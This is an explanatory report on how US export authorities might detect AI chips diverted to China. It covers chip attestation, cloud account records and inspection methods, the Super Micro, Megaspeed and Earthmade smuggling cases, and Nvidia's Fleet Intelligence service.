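# Cloud account records and chip identifiers in detecting diverted AI chips

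## AI chip diversion and the records that might reveal it

AI chip diversion is the movement of an export-controlled AI chip to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow. AI chips are processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides where advanced AI chips may go. It does this by writing and enforcing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses.

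Chip identifiers and cloud account records might help BIS find diverted chips. A chip identifier is any value that singles out one chip, such as the serial number on its label or a secret key inside it. Companies that rent out computing power keep cloud account records, which show who each customer is, how it pays, and which machines it rented and for how long. Both kinds of data already exist for commercial reasons, because manufacturers have to honor warranties and cloud companies have to bill customers. It is much less clear whether BIS could base an investigation or a penalty on them. That depends first on what the controls forbid and how a chip travels.

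### What the controls restrict

The United States imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. The regulations define controlled chips by their performance and also cover servers that contain them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rules in force since November 19, 2026. A supplier needs a license to send these goods to countries in three BIS groups, which reflect national-security, missile-technology and arms-embargo concerns. Because of the risk of diversion, a supplier also needs a license to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States.

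BIS license requirements depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are shipped. A license is required if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, even if the buyer itself is located elsewhere, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Some chips can still be exported to China under license. In January 2026, BIS changed how it reviews applications for certain chips in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register text include limiting shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive and requiring the recipient to screen out unauthorized remote users.

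The newest part of the controls covers remote use. Since November 2026, a license requirement also applies to chips in a data center that gives companies from the embargoed countries or Macau more than a set amount of computing power. Chips already in place can fall under this requirement if the use of their capacity changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A chip can therefore go from lawful to diverted without being moved.

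### From the factory to the server room

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them, some to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and some through distributors. The few large distributors are TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and scattered across the world. This account comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide for policymakers first published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

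Legal responsibility also weakens as chips are resold. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. The legal meaning of knowledge is broader than the ordinary one. A "red flag", such as an order that makes no sense for the buyer's business, creates a duty to ask questions, and a seller cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the answers. Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law still applies to the goods abroad. But BIS needs company records held abroad to pursue them, and a criminal case requires extradition.

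In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Until that last step, every document would have described a plausible sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts the case and adds that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up online, whereas investigators can need years to expose one.

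BIS does hold records of exports. Sellers file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and license applications name quantities and end users. Together, these filings show what has been exported over time, but not what a particular building contains today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The exception was a program for data centers that BIS had approved in advance as "validated end users," which had to keep such logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald point to that program as a model, but the November rule has since abolished it, according to the law firm Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

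The gap is therefore more basic than a lack of tracking devices. As CNAS argued in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), BIS cannot reliably tell where chips are *supposed* to be, which makes it hard to notice that any are missing. CNAS proposed a registry of exported chips and random inspections. The arithmetic behind the proposal is simple. Suppose that *S* controlled chips exist abroad and that smugglers have taken *N* of them. To find at least one missing chip with probability *p*, inspectors must check

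*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

chips at random. With a million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled, and a 90 percent chance of detection, *n* comes to 229. Repeating the exercise every six months takes about 460 inspections a year. The formula assumes that the registry is complete and that an inspector can tell a genuine chip from a fake. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald were still recommending that BIS create the registry.

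Nobody knows how many AI chips are diverted. In 2023, CNAS estimated that the year's total for China would be in the hundreds, perhaps the low thousands. Aarne and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* cites a later CNAS estimate of more than 100,000 for 2024. Some of the difference between these estimates must be real growth, and some comes from differences in method.

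### What BIS has to work with

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The figures below for the enforcement unit and its officials abroad come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), and the figures for the whole agency come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, by the lawyer Torres (2026).

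| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency, budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit, budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement unit, positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Congress had not granted the request by early December 2026. The House committee's bill would give BIS the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*. The Senate version would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. A stopgap law keeps government spending largely at 2026 levels until December 11, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Kessler also said the enforcement unit ought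 to be "orders of magnitude larger", but even the full request would only slightly more than double its headcount.

The caseload supports his point, though BIS is an interested party. Its agents each had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). BIS also conducts end-use checks, in which officials verify a buyer before a sale or the goods after it. According to Aarne and Grunewald, BIS does about 1,500 of these checks a year across all controlled goods, and has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer's territory includes four of the five countries that the November rule singled out for diversion risk.

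Aarne and Grunewald propose that private auditors accredited by BIS carry out routine inspections. They estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips, weighted toward large sites, would give a 95 percent chance of catching the diversion of any one chip within six months. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' price. No such program exists, but if these estimates are even roughly right, the main obstacles to inspection are BIS's lack of staff and of a list of what to inspect, rather than money.

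BIS's data tools have long been weak. In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, interviewed current and former BIS staff for *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. They described trade databases that crashed routinely and analysts who worked mainly with Google searches and Excel. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* dates some of the agency's systems to 2006 and 2008. BIS may have improved matters since, but in May 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, still called its core technology antiquated in a letter his office published as *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*. His example was chip parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that reached the Chinese company Huawei through an intermediary,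 Sophgo. A private firm that specializes in taking chips apart found them and alerted TSMC, which told BIS.

### Where, who and for what

An investigator may want to know where a chip is, who is using it, or what they are using it for. Avellar and Grunewald sort their verification methods into these three categories, which they call end-location, end-user and end-use. The distinction matters because investigators can learn different things from cloud account records and chip identifiers, and can easily expect one to provide information that only the other can.

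Chip identifiers help answer the first question. An identifier lets someone confirm that a chip, whether in front of them or at the other end of a network connection, is the one in the export file. It doesn't contain the chip's location, which has to be established separately. An inspector who reads a serial number in a server room in Johor knows where the chip is from being there. A delay-based location check instead times the chip's signed reply to a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. An identifier reveals almost nothing about the user, because it stays the same even though a rented chip may serve many customers in a month.

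Cloud account records bear on the second question and, to a limited extent, on the third. They show who the customer was and how much computing the customer had, but not what it was for. Thousands of chips running together for weeks look like the training of a large model, but the log does not show whether the model is for customer service or military intelligence. An investigator can compare the amount of computing with the customer's line of business. An enormous bill for a small biology laboratory, for example, would be worth investigating. However, Avellar and Grunewald write that some of the most dangerous uses, including weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. The records also give only the site to which the provider says it assigned the work.

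Cloud account records and chip identifiers are each best suited to detecting diversion that the other misses. Chips that smugglers have installed in a private server room in Shenzhen may have no cloud customers, and therefore no account records to examine. Location checks will not detect a barred company renting chips through an intermediary if the chips are where their license says they should be.

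### Three grades of identifier

The weakest identifier is the serial number that a manufacturer prints on a board or server. Anyone can read it, even when the machine has no power, but it is easy to copy with a label printer. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants put serial-number stickers on dummy servers for inspectors to find.

A number that software reports is harder to fake because a dummy cannot produce one. A driver or management program on a running server reads the number from the device and passes it to a dashboard or database. But whoever administers the server also controls this software and can in principle make it report a different number.

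The strongest identifier is a secret key inside the device. The chip uses it to sign a fresh message, and anyone with the matching public information can check the signature without seeing the key. This signed statement, called an attestation, proves the chip's identity and the state of its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. A forger would have to extract the key or get the genuine chip to answer on the fake's behalf. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors screen chips by their printed numbers first, then use attestation to confirm the results. Attestation works only when the chip is switched on and, for a remote check, connected, so inspectors can identify a chip stored unpowered in a warehouse only by its label.

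### What a cloud account record contains

Practice varies between providers, but a full record would hold most of the following:

- the customer's legal name, registration number and address, with its parent company, beneficial owners and directors
- the use that the customer declared when it opened the account
- payment details, including who actually pays
- logins, with times and network addresses
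- the machines that the provider allocated, and when
- the chip-hours that it billed
- measured use, such as how busy the chips were and sometimes how much power they drew

These entries are not equally reliable. The customer supplies its own name, owners and purpose, so the accuracy of those entries depends on the provider's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which examine who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. The allocation logs and bills come from the provider's own systems, so a customer cannot easily falsify them, although a dishonest provider could. Machine telemetry, meaning technical readings from hardware such as temperature and errors, becomes evidence about a customer only once someone links the machine to an account.

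### Five tests of a settled tool

A method that works in a demonstration may still be of little use to an agency deciding where to investigate. This report uses five tests of its own to distinguish a promising prototype from an established enforcement tool. Neither BIS nor any court has adopted them as a standard.

1. Measured error rates. Someone has to have established how often the method flags an innocent chip or customer and how often it misses a guilty one. Small rates can matter a great deal. If a check on a million chips wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, equal to two thirds of the end-use checks that BIS now conducts in a year. Misses are harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the chips that smugglers have taken.

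2. Coverage of the chips or accounts that matter. A feature on the newest chips does nothing for the older ones already abroad. Records from the largest American cloud companies reveal nothing about customers of a small neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI computing. Where participation is voluntary, smugglers can be expected to decline.

3. Legal authority to collect. BIS, or somebody acting for it, needs a right to demand the data from whoever holds it, and that holder is often a foreign company under foreign law.

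4. Reliability as evidence. An anomaly may justify a telephone call and yet fall well short of supporting a penalty or a conviction. A court will want to know who produced the record and who could have altered it.

5. An agreed procedure after an alert. Somebody must receive the alert, the chip's owner must know what it has to show and by when, and there must be a consequence if it shows nothing. This is easy to neglect. CSIS found that BIS's analysts, for all their poor software, were already identifying more suspicious companies than its agents could visit, and better detection alone would lengthen that queue.

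### How two specialists rate the options

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that they think BIS or private firms could implement within about a year. They call a method "established" if it is already used in export enforcement or another verification system, "relatively established" if a closely related method is, and "novel" if it is not yet used in either. The effectiveness ratings assume three kinds of opponent: well-resourced organizations with links to a state, businesses that buy through shell companies, and brokers who specialize in supplying prohibited customers.

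| Method | Question | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documentation checks | Where | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Where | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Where | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive (setup only) |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Where | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
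| Random requests to return a chip | Where | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Where | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced KYC checks | Who | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of KYC compliance | Who | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Checks of declared use against line of business | For what | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
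| Compute provisioning audits | For what | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The two methods that make the fullest use of chip identifiers and cloud account records are both new. Delay-based location verification relies on the key inside the chip. In a compute provisioning audit, an auditor uses cloud account records such as allocation logs, bills and usage figures to work out how much computing each customer received. On-site inspection is the only method that is both established and highly rated, but it also takes the most staff.

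Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge in their appendix that the ratings reflect their own judgment, not empirical testing. Some ratings look generous by their own definitions. "High" means difficult to evade for all three sorts of opponent, including those with a state behind them. The landmark-server method gets this rating even though, as they explain, an operator could use very fast private fiber to make a chip appear to be somewhere else, an adversary could take over a landmark server, and the method cannot follow a chip in transit. On-site inspection gets the same rating, even though they also describe the dummy servers. They would presumably reply that no single method has to be proof against evasion, since each adds to the smuggler's costs and those costs accumulate when BIS combines the methods. That is a fair argument for using several methods at once, but it does not supply an error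 rate for any of them.

The rating of compute provisioning audits also became outdated quickly. Avellar and Grunewald described the law as of July 2026, when the EAR did not directly regulate cloud access, and presented these audits as a way to enforce possible future limits. BIS imposed such a limit four months later, when nobody had yet tried the audits in export enforcement.

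## The Super Micro and Megaspeed investigations

Investigators have so far built their chip-smuggling cases mostly from purchase orders, messages, payments and visits to warehouses. Two investigations show how much that evidence can prove. In one, prosecutors have charged three men linked to the American server builder Super Micro, and one has pleaded guilty. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials have suspected since 2024. As of mid-November 2026, they had announced no charges.

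### The alleged Super Micro scheme

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the Super Micro indictment on March 19, 2026. It charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a company co-founder who was a board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant, as it noted the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (Supermicro, 2026).

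Prosecutors accuse the men of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government. Their account of the route, in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, remains an allegation apart from whatever Sun admitted in his plea.

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call only "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use.
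2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
3. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to China, although nobody involved had a license to send them there.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all the servers it bought, though news reports often give it as the value of the diverted goods. The Department of Justice gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least about $510 million worth went to China. It isn't clear how many machines that was. An FBI official quoted in the release spoke of "hundreds of servers", which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of dummy servers that the defendants allegedly used to cover for them.

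As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also say that Chang helped control access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases. The leases made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-center space for all the servers it was buying, which included machines with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips.

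Prosecutors allege that the group set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical copies of Super Micro's machines, to show auditors at the places where Company-1 supposedly kept its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit that Super Micro conducted in August 2025. Scannell (2026) reported for CNN, in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, that Sun allegedly once sent photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense.

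The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, according to the indictment, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the dummies from the August audit. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on both the boxes and the dummies, then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald write that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

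### Why a label check could pass

The Department of Justice describes the staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the inspectors were deceived. But a check that relied on labels could not have exposed the dummies. In such a check, the inspector compares the stickers in the building with a list of serial numbers from the exporter's records. A match shows only that the sticker is present, and the inspector has to assume that it is still on its original machine and that the machine is real. Company-1 had physical control of the stickers and the machines, and as the buyer it could know which numbers would be on the list, so every number could match even if none of the chips were in the building.

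The boxes made it easier to pass off dummies as real servers. In a working data center, an inspector can ask the operator to show a server's details on a screen, and a dummy would have none. But an inspector wouldn't expect a boxed server in a warehouse to be running. To test it, the inspector would have to unpack it and connect it to a suitable power supply, and a short visit may not leave time for that.

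Nor would checking more labels have helped. The CNAS formula for random inspections, given in the previous section, assumes that inspectors always recognize a fake. Suppose instead that smugglers leave a dummy in place of every stolen chip and that an inspector recognizes a dummy with probability *q*. The required number of checks becomes

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *qN*/*S*)

with the other symbols as before. In the earlier example, which needed 229 checks, the number rises to about 2,300 if inspectors recognize only one dummy in ten. If they read only the labels and every label matches the list, *q* is zero and no number of checks is enough.

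Based on the case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors compare the credentials of the people they meet with those the company submitted in advance, which might have exposed the supposed legal assistant. They also recommend checking the stickers for tampering and testing whether the equipment works. The equipment test is probably the most useful of these steps because a non-working replica would fail it. Attestation would also confirm the chip's identity.

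The evidence that prosecutors have described publicly is more traditional. It includes encrypted messages about how many servers to order and where in China to send them, false documents, camera footage and payments through New York financial institutions. Such messages can show what the defendants knew and intended, which no chip identifier can do. But they did not stop the shipments, and prosecutors brought charges ten months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China.

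### Where the Super Micro case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, under a deal with prosecutors. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). He has left Super Micro's board.

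Sun's plea supports the prosecutors' account of his own role, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew. Super Micro presents itself as a victim of the deception. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators. Its independent directors have opened an inquiry into the conduct alleged in the indictment and the company's export compliance program.

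### What investigators found at Megaspeed

According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. It was almost unknown in the industry, yet it soon bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Most of what the public knows about these purchases comes from a New York Times investigation. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, the chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that may have served Chinese companies remotely, and Megaspeed's office in Singapore was nearly empty.

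In September 2024 a BIS official visited the Malaysian data center of Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, because the size of the purchases had raised suspicions. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes. According to three people cited in an Arabic summary of the same investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, US officials worried that Megaspeed might ship the equipment elsewhere after the inspection. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive proof.

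The boxes could have had an innocent explanation. A company that buys chips faster than it can build or power its data centers will have some in storage, and installing thousands of servers takes time. But boxed chips are also easy to move. The visit established, at most, that some equipment was in Malaysia on one day in September 2024.

Megaspeed says it complies fully with US export controls. An Nvidia spokesman told the New York Times that Nvidia had confirmed that Megaspeed was based in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders, and that it had found no evidence of chips being smuggled to China. The newspaper also reported that Megaspeed had placed no new orders recently. A likely reason is that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, which the US government disclosed in November 2026.

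The Commerce and Justice departments made that disclosure in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. They said that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers conducted an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* and Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* give this timeline but not the results of the June check. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's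 police have also been investigating whether the company broke local law.

The first inspection appears to have had a basic weakness. The official visited Malaysia in September 2024, and investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records eight months later. If that was their first such request, the official had no full list of the chips that should have been there and could not have known how many were missing.

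Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national-security warnings. US officials have disagreed about evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited Alice Huang. According to a CNN report cited by MeriTalk, Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Even if they do, they will still have to establish where the chips are and who has used them.

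### Two claims that need different records

Press accounts often conflate two separate claims about Megaspeed. Shilov, for example, writes that the company allegedly made its processors available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Moving the chips to China without a license would plainly break the export rules. Renting them out from Malaysia was not necessarily illegal at the time, although Megaspeed might have broken US rules if it was acting on behalf of a Chinese company. Since November 19, 2026, remote use on a large enough scale can itself require a license.

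| | Chips moved to China | Chinese customers used chips that stayed abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Records that would test the claim | Serial numbers sold to Megaspeed, compared with working chips found at its sites on several dates; freight and customs papers | Account records with each customer's name, ultimate parent, payments, logins, allocated machines and billed hours |
| Who holds them | Nvidia, server builders, shipping companies and customs agencies | Megaspeed and any company that resells its computing power |
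| What would count against the claim | All the chips are present and working at each visit | Customers with no Chinese parent account for all the use |
| Main weakness | Megaspeed could move chips between visits | A shell company could rent the chips for somebody else |

Evidence that helps clear Megaspeed of sending chips to China could support the claim that Chinese customers used them remotely. For example, if genuine records showed every chip running day and night in Malaysia for a customer in Shanghai, the chips could not have been in China at the time, but Chinese use would be certain. If billing records showed too few hours for the number of chips, some chips might have left Malaysia, or they might still be in their boxes. An auditor would need to compare the bills with a physical count.

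According to the news outlets, the joint statement mentions Nvidia's sales records, a site visit and an interview, but no request for Megaspeed's customer accounts. Investigators may well have obtained them since, and the government has good reason not to discuss evidence in an open criminal case. But sales records and site visits bear mainly on the first claim, because they can show how many chips Megaspeed bought and whether those chips are still in place, but not who logged in to use them.

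In her letter, Cantwell also raised the issue of remote use, citing reporting that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. MeriTalk's account of the letter does not identify the chips as Megaspeed's, and an investigator would need allocation logs to show that they were.

### Earthmade and hidden trackers

Prosecutors relied on similar paper evidence in a case against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him on October 1, 2026. The indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China while telling manufacturers that they were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. At the time, exporters did not need a license to send this hardware to those two countries. Lui faces one count each of conspiracy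 to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. The Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment for its article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

Prosecutors reconstructed the route of one order from shipping and sales documents and an email. A purchase order records 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million, and a packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone on to China. Only the email is inconsistent with an honest sale. Prosecutors also say that in 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia, which are unusual buyers for AI servers.

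Investigators cannot count on finding an email like that. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips by mobile network, compares Earthmade with a 2025 case in which Los Angeles prosecutors charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia. According to the paper, investigators in both cases worked out what had happened from shipping and payment records, months or years later, and the chips themselves gave no information about their location.

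In August 2025, Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. A tracker can reveal a diversion while it is happening, which neither a packing list nor a later inspection can do. However, a tracker hidden in the packaging will stay behind if smugglers repack the server, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. Officials also have to place the tracker before the goods leave, so somebody must already suspect the buyer. And it doesn't help identify who rents a chip after it arrives.

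### How many chips have smugglers moved?

By November 2026, US authorities had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed. These cases involve billions of dollars' worth of chips, but they include only the schemes that investigators have found.

Estimates of the whole trade, including the CNAS figures, vary widely. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, the New York Times investigation cited experts who thought smuggling networks had moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of banned chips in all. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025.

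The Earthmade order gives a rough price for converting the $1 billion into a number of chips. Its 27 servers cost $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. If each server held eight H100 chips, the usual number, that is about $35,000 per chip. At this price, $1 billion would buy around 28,000 chips, or about 114,000 over a full year at the same pace. This is close to the CNAS estimate of more than 100,000 for 2024, though the agreement may be partly luck. Newer chips cost more and smugglers charge a premium, so $1 billion would buy fewer chips than this calculation suggests.

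The Super Micro allegations suggest that the $1 billion estimate may be too low. If prosecutors are right, a single scheme sent servers worth at least $510 million to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. That is about half the estimated total for all smugglers over three months, although the two periods may only partly overlap.

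## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the identity of a chip

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed any test that required a response from the chip. Nvidia already runs such a test in a free service called Fleet Intelligence. It first offered the service to help data-center operators find faulty or overheating chips, and later promoted it as a defense against smuggling. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it.

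### One identity check, step by step

Fleet Intelligence depends on an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each server. According to the description Nvidia published with the general release in May 2026, an identity check works as follows once an operator has installed the agent.

1. The agent requests measurements from the chip. In attestation, a measurement is a short digital fingerprint of the chip's firmware and settings. Any change to the firmware changes the fingerprint.
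2. The chip signs the measurements with a key stored inside it. Certificates, which are signed statements from the manufacturer, link that key to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed package, which Nvidia calls "evidence", over a secure connection to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares the measurements with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of expected values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware.
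5. The service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the result appears on the operator's dashboard.

The check runs daily, and the operator can also start it on demand. Attestation schemes normally make the chip sign a new random number along with its measurements, so that nobody can record a valid response and replay it.

Nvidia took this technology from confidential computing, which lets customers run sensitive work on somebody else's machines. A cloud customer wants proof that the operator has not tampered with the hardware. In export enforcement, the authorities need the proof, and the operator, which installs the agent, may be the suspect. The operator cannot forge the chip's signature, but it can choose which servers to enroll and when to disconnect them.

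### What a pass proves

A pass proves that a genuine Nvidia chip produced the answer and that its firmware matches a version Nvidia knows, neither of which a sticker can prove.

Passing the check doesn't show who owns the chip, who uses it, what it is used for, or even which country it is in. A smuggled chip with its original firmware would pass in Shenzhen just as it would in Johor.

A failed check is also ambiguous. The check is meant to confirm that a chip's configuration is untampered and up to date, so an honest operator who has fallen behind on firmware updates might fail it. An investigator would need to rule out such causes before suspecting tampering. Nvidia has published no figures on how often genuine chips fail the check.

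The result depends on Nvidia even when another company does the checking. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, can examine an Nvidia chip's evidence with software on the customer's premises, but the software still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. An agency such as BIS could therefore have someone else run the check, but it would have to trust Nvidia's data. That may be acceptable, since Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping counterfeits off the market, but it is less acceptable when Nvidia's own sales are under investigation.

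### What the agent sends

The agent sends much more than attestation evidence. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each field and the reason for collecting it. The table groups the main fields.

| Group | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| Chip | Serial number, unique identifier, model, architecture, memory size, firmware version, position in the server |
| Server | Name, unique identifiers, last start-up time, operating system, driver and other software versions, processor type, memory |
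| Network | Public and private internet addresses, network interface names, hardware addresses of the network cards |
| Storage | Disk model, vendor, serial number, capacity, space used |
| Activity | Chip and memory utilization, clock speeds, time the tensor cores are busy, traffic between chips |
| Power and heat | Current power draw, total energy used, power limits, temperatures |
| Faults | Memory errors, driver errors, failures on the links between chips |

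Some of this data would help an investigator. Weeks of heavy traffic between chips and heavy activity in their tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models, would suggest a large AI job. A chip with almost no activity might not have a customer yet, or it might be held for a buyer in China. But the list has no fields for the customer, contract, payment or declared purpose. Nvidia suggests that operators can use the energy readings to see which tenants consume the most power, but operators would have to match the readings with their own account records.

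The list also contains little evidence of location. The closest items are the network addresses, but a server in China could reach the internet through a relay in Malaysia. Operators can sort machines into "compute zones" by data center, state or country, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows that they assign the machines themselves. A new machine appears as "Unassigned" until someone assigns it. The zone is therefore the operator's own claim and is no more reliable than an entry on a shipping form.

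The chip's signature doesn't protect these fields either. In Nvidia's description, the chip signs the measurements of its firmware, while the agent gathers network addresses and much of the other information from the server, which the operator controls. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code under a license that lets anyone inspect and modify it. Customers can confirm that the agent only reads data, but a dishonest one could write a version that sends a false address. Open code is still the better choice, because few operators would want to install a program they can't inspect on a supplier's orders, and smugglers could probably work out how to alter such a program anyway.

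### Who can see the data

The data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and the operator logs in to an Nvidia account to see it. Access depends on the user's organization and team. The operator creates the enrollment tokens that link new machines to its account and can revoke those tokens. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, though the operator can change the period. The default could be too short for a slow investigation, since the Megaspeed inquiry, for example, has already lasted more than two years.

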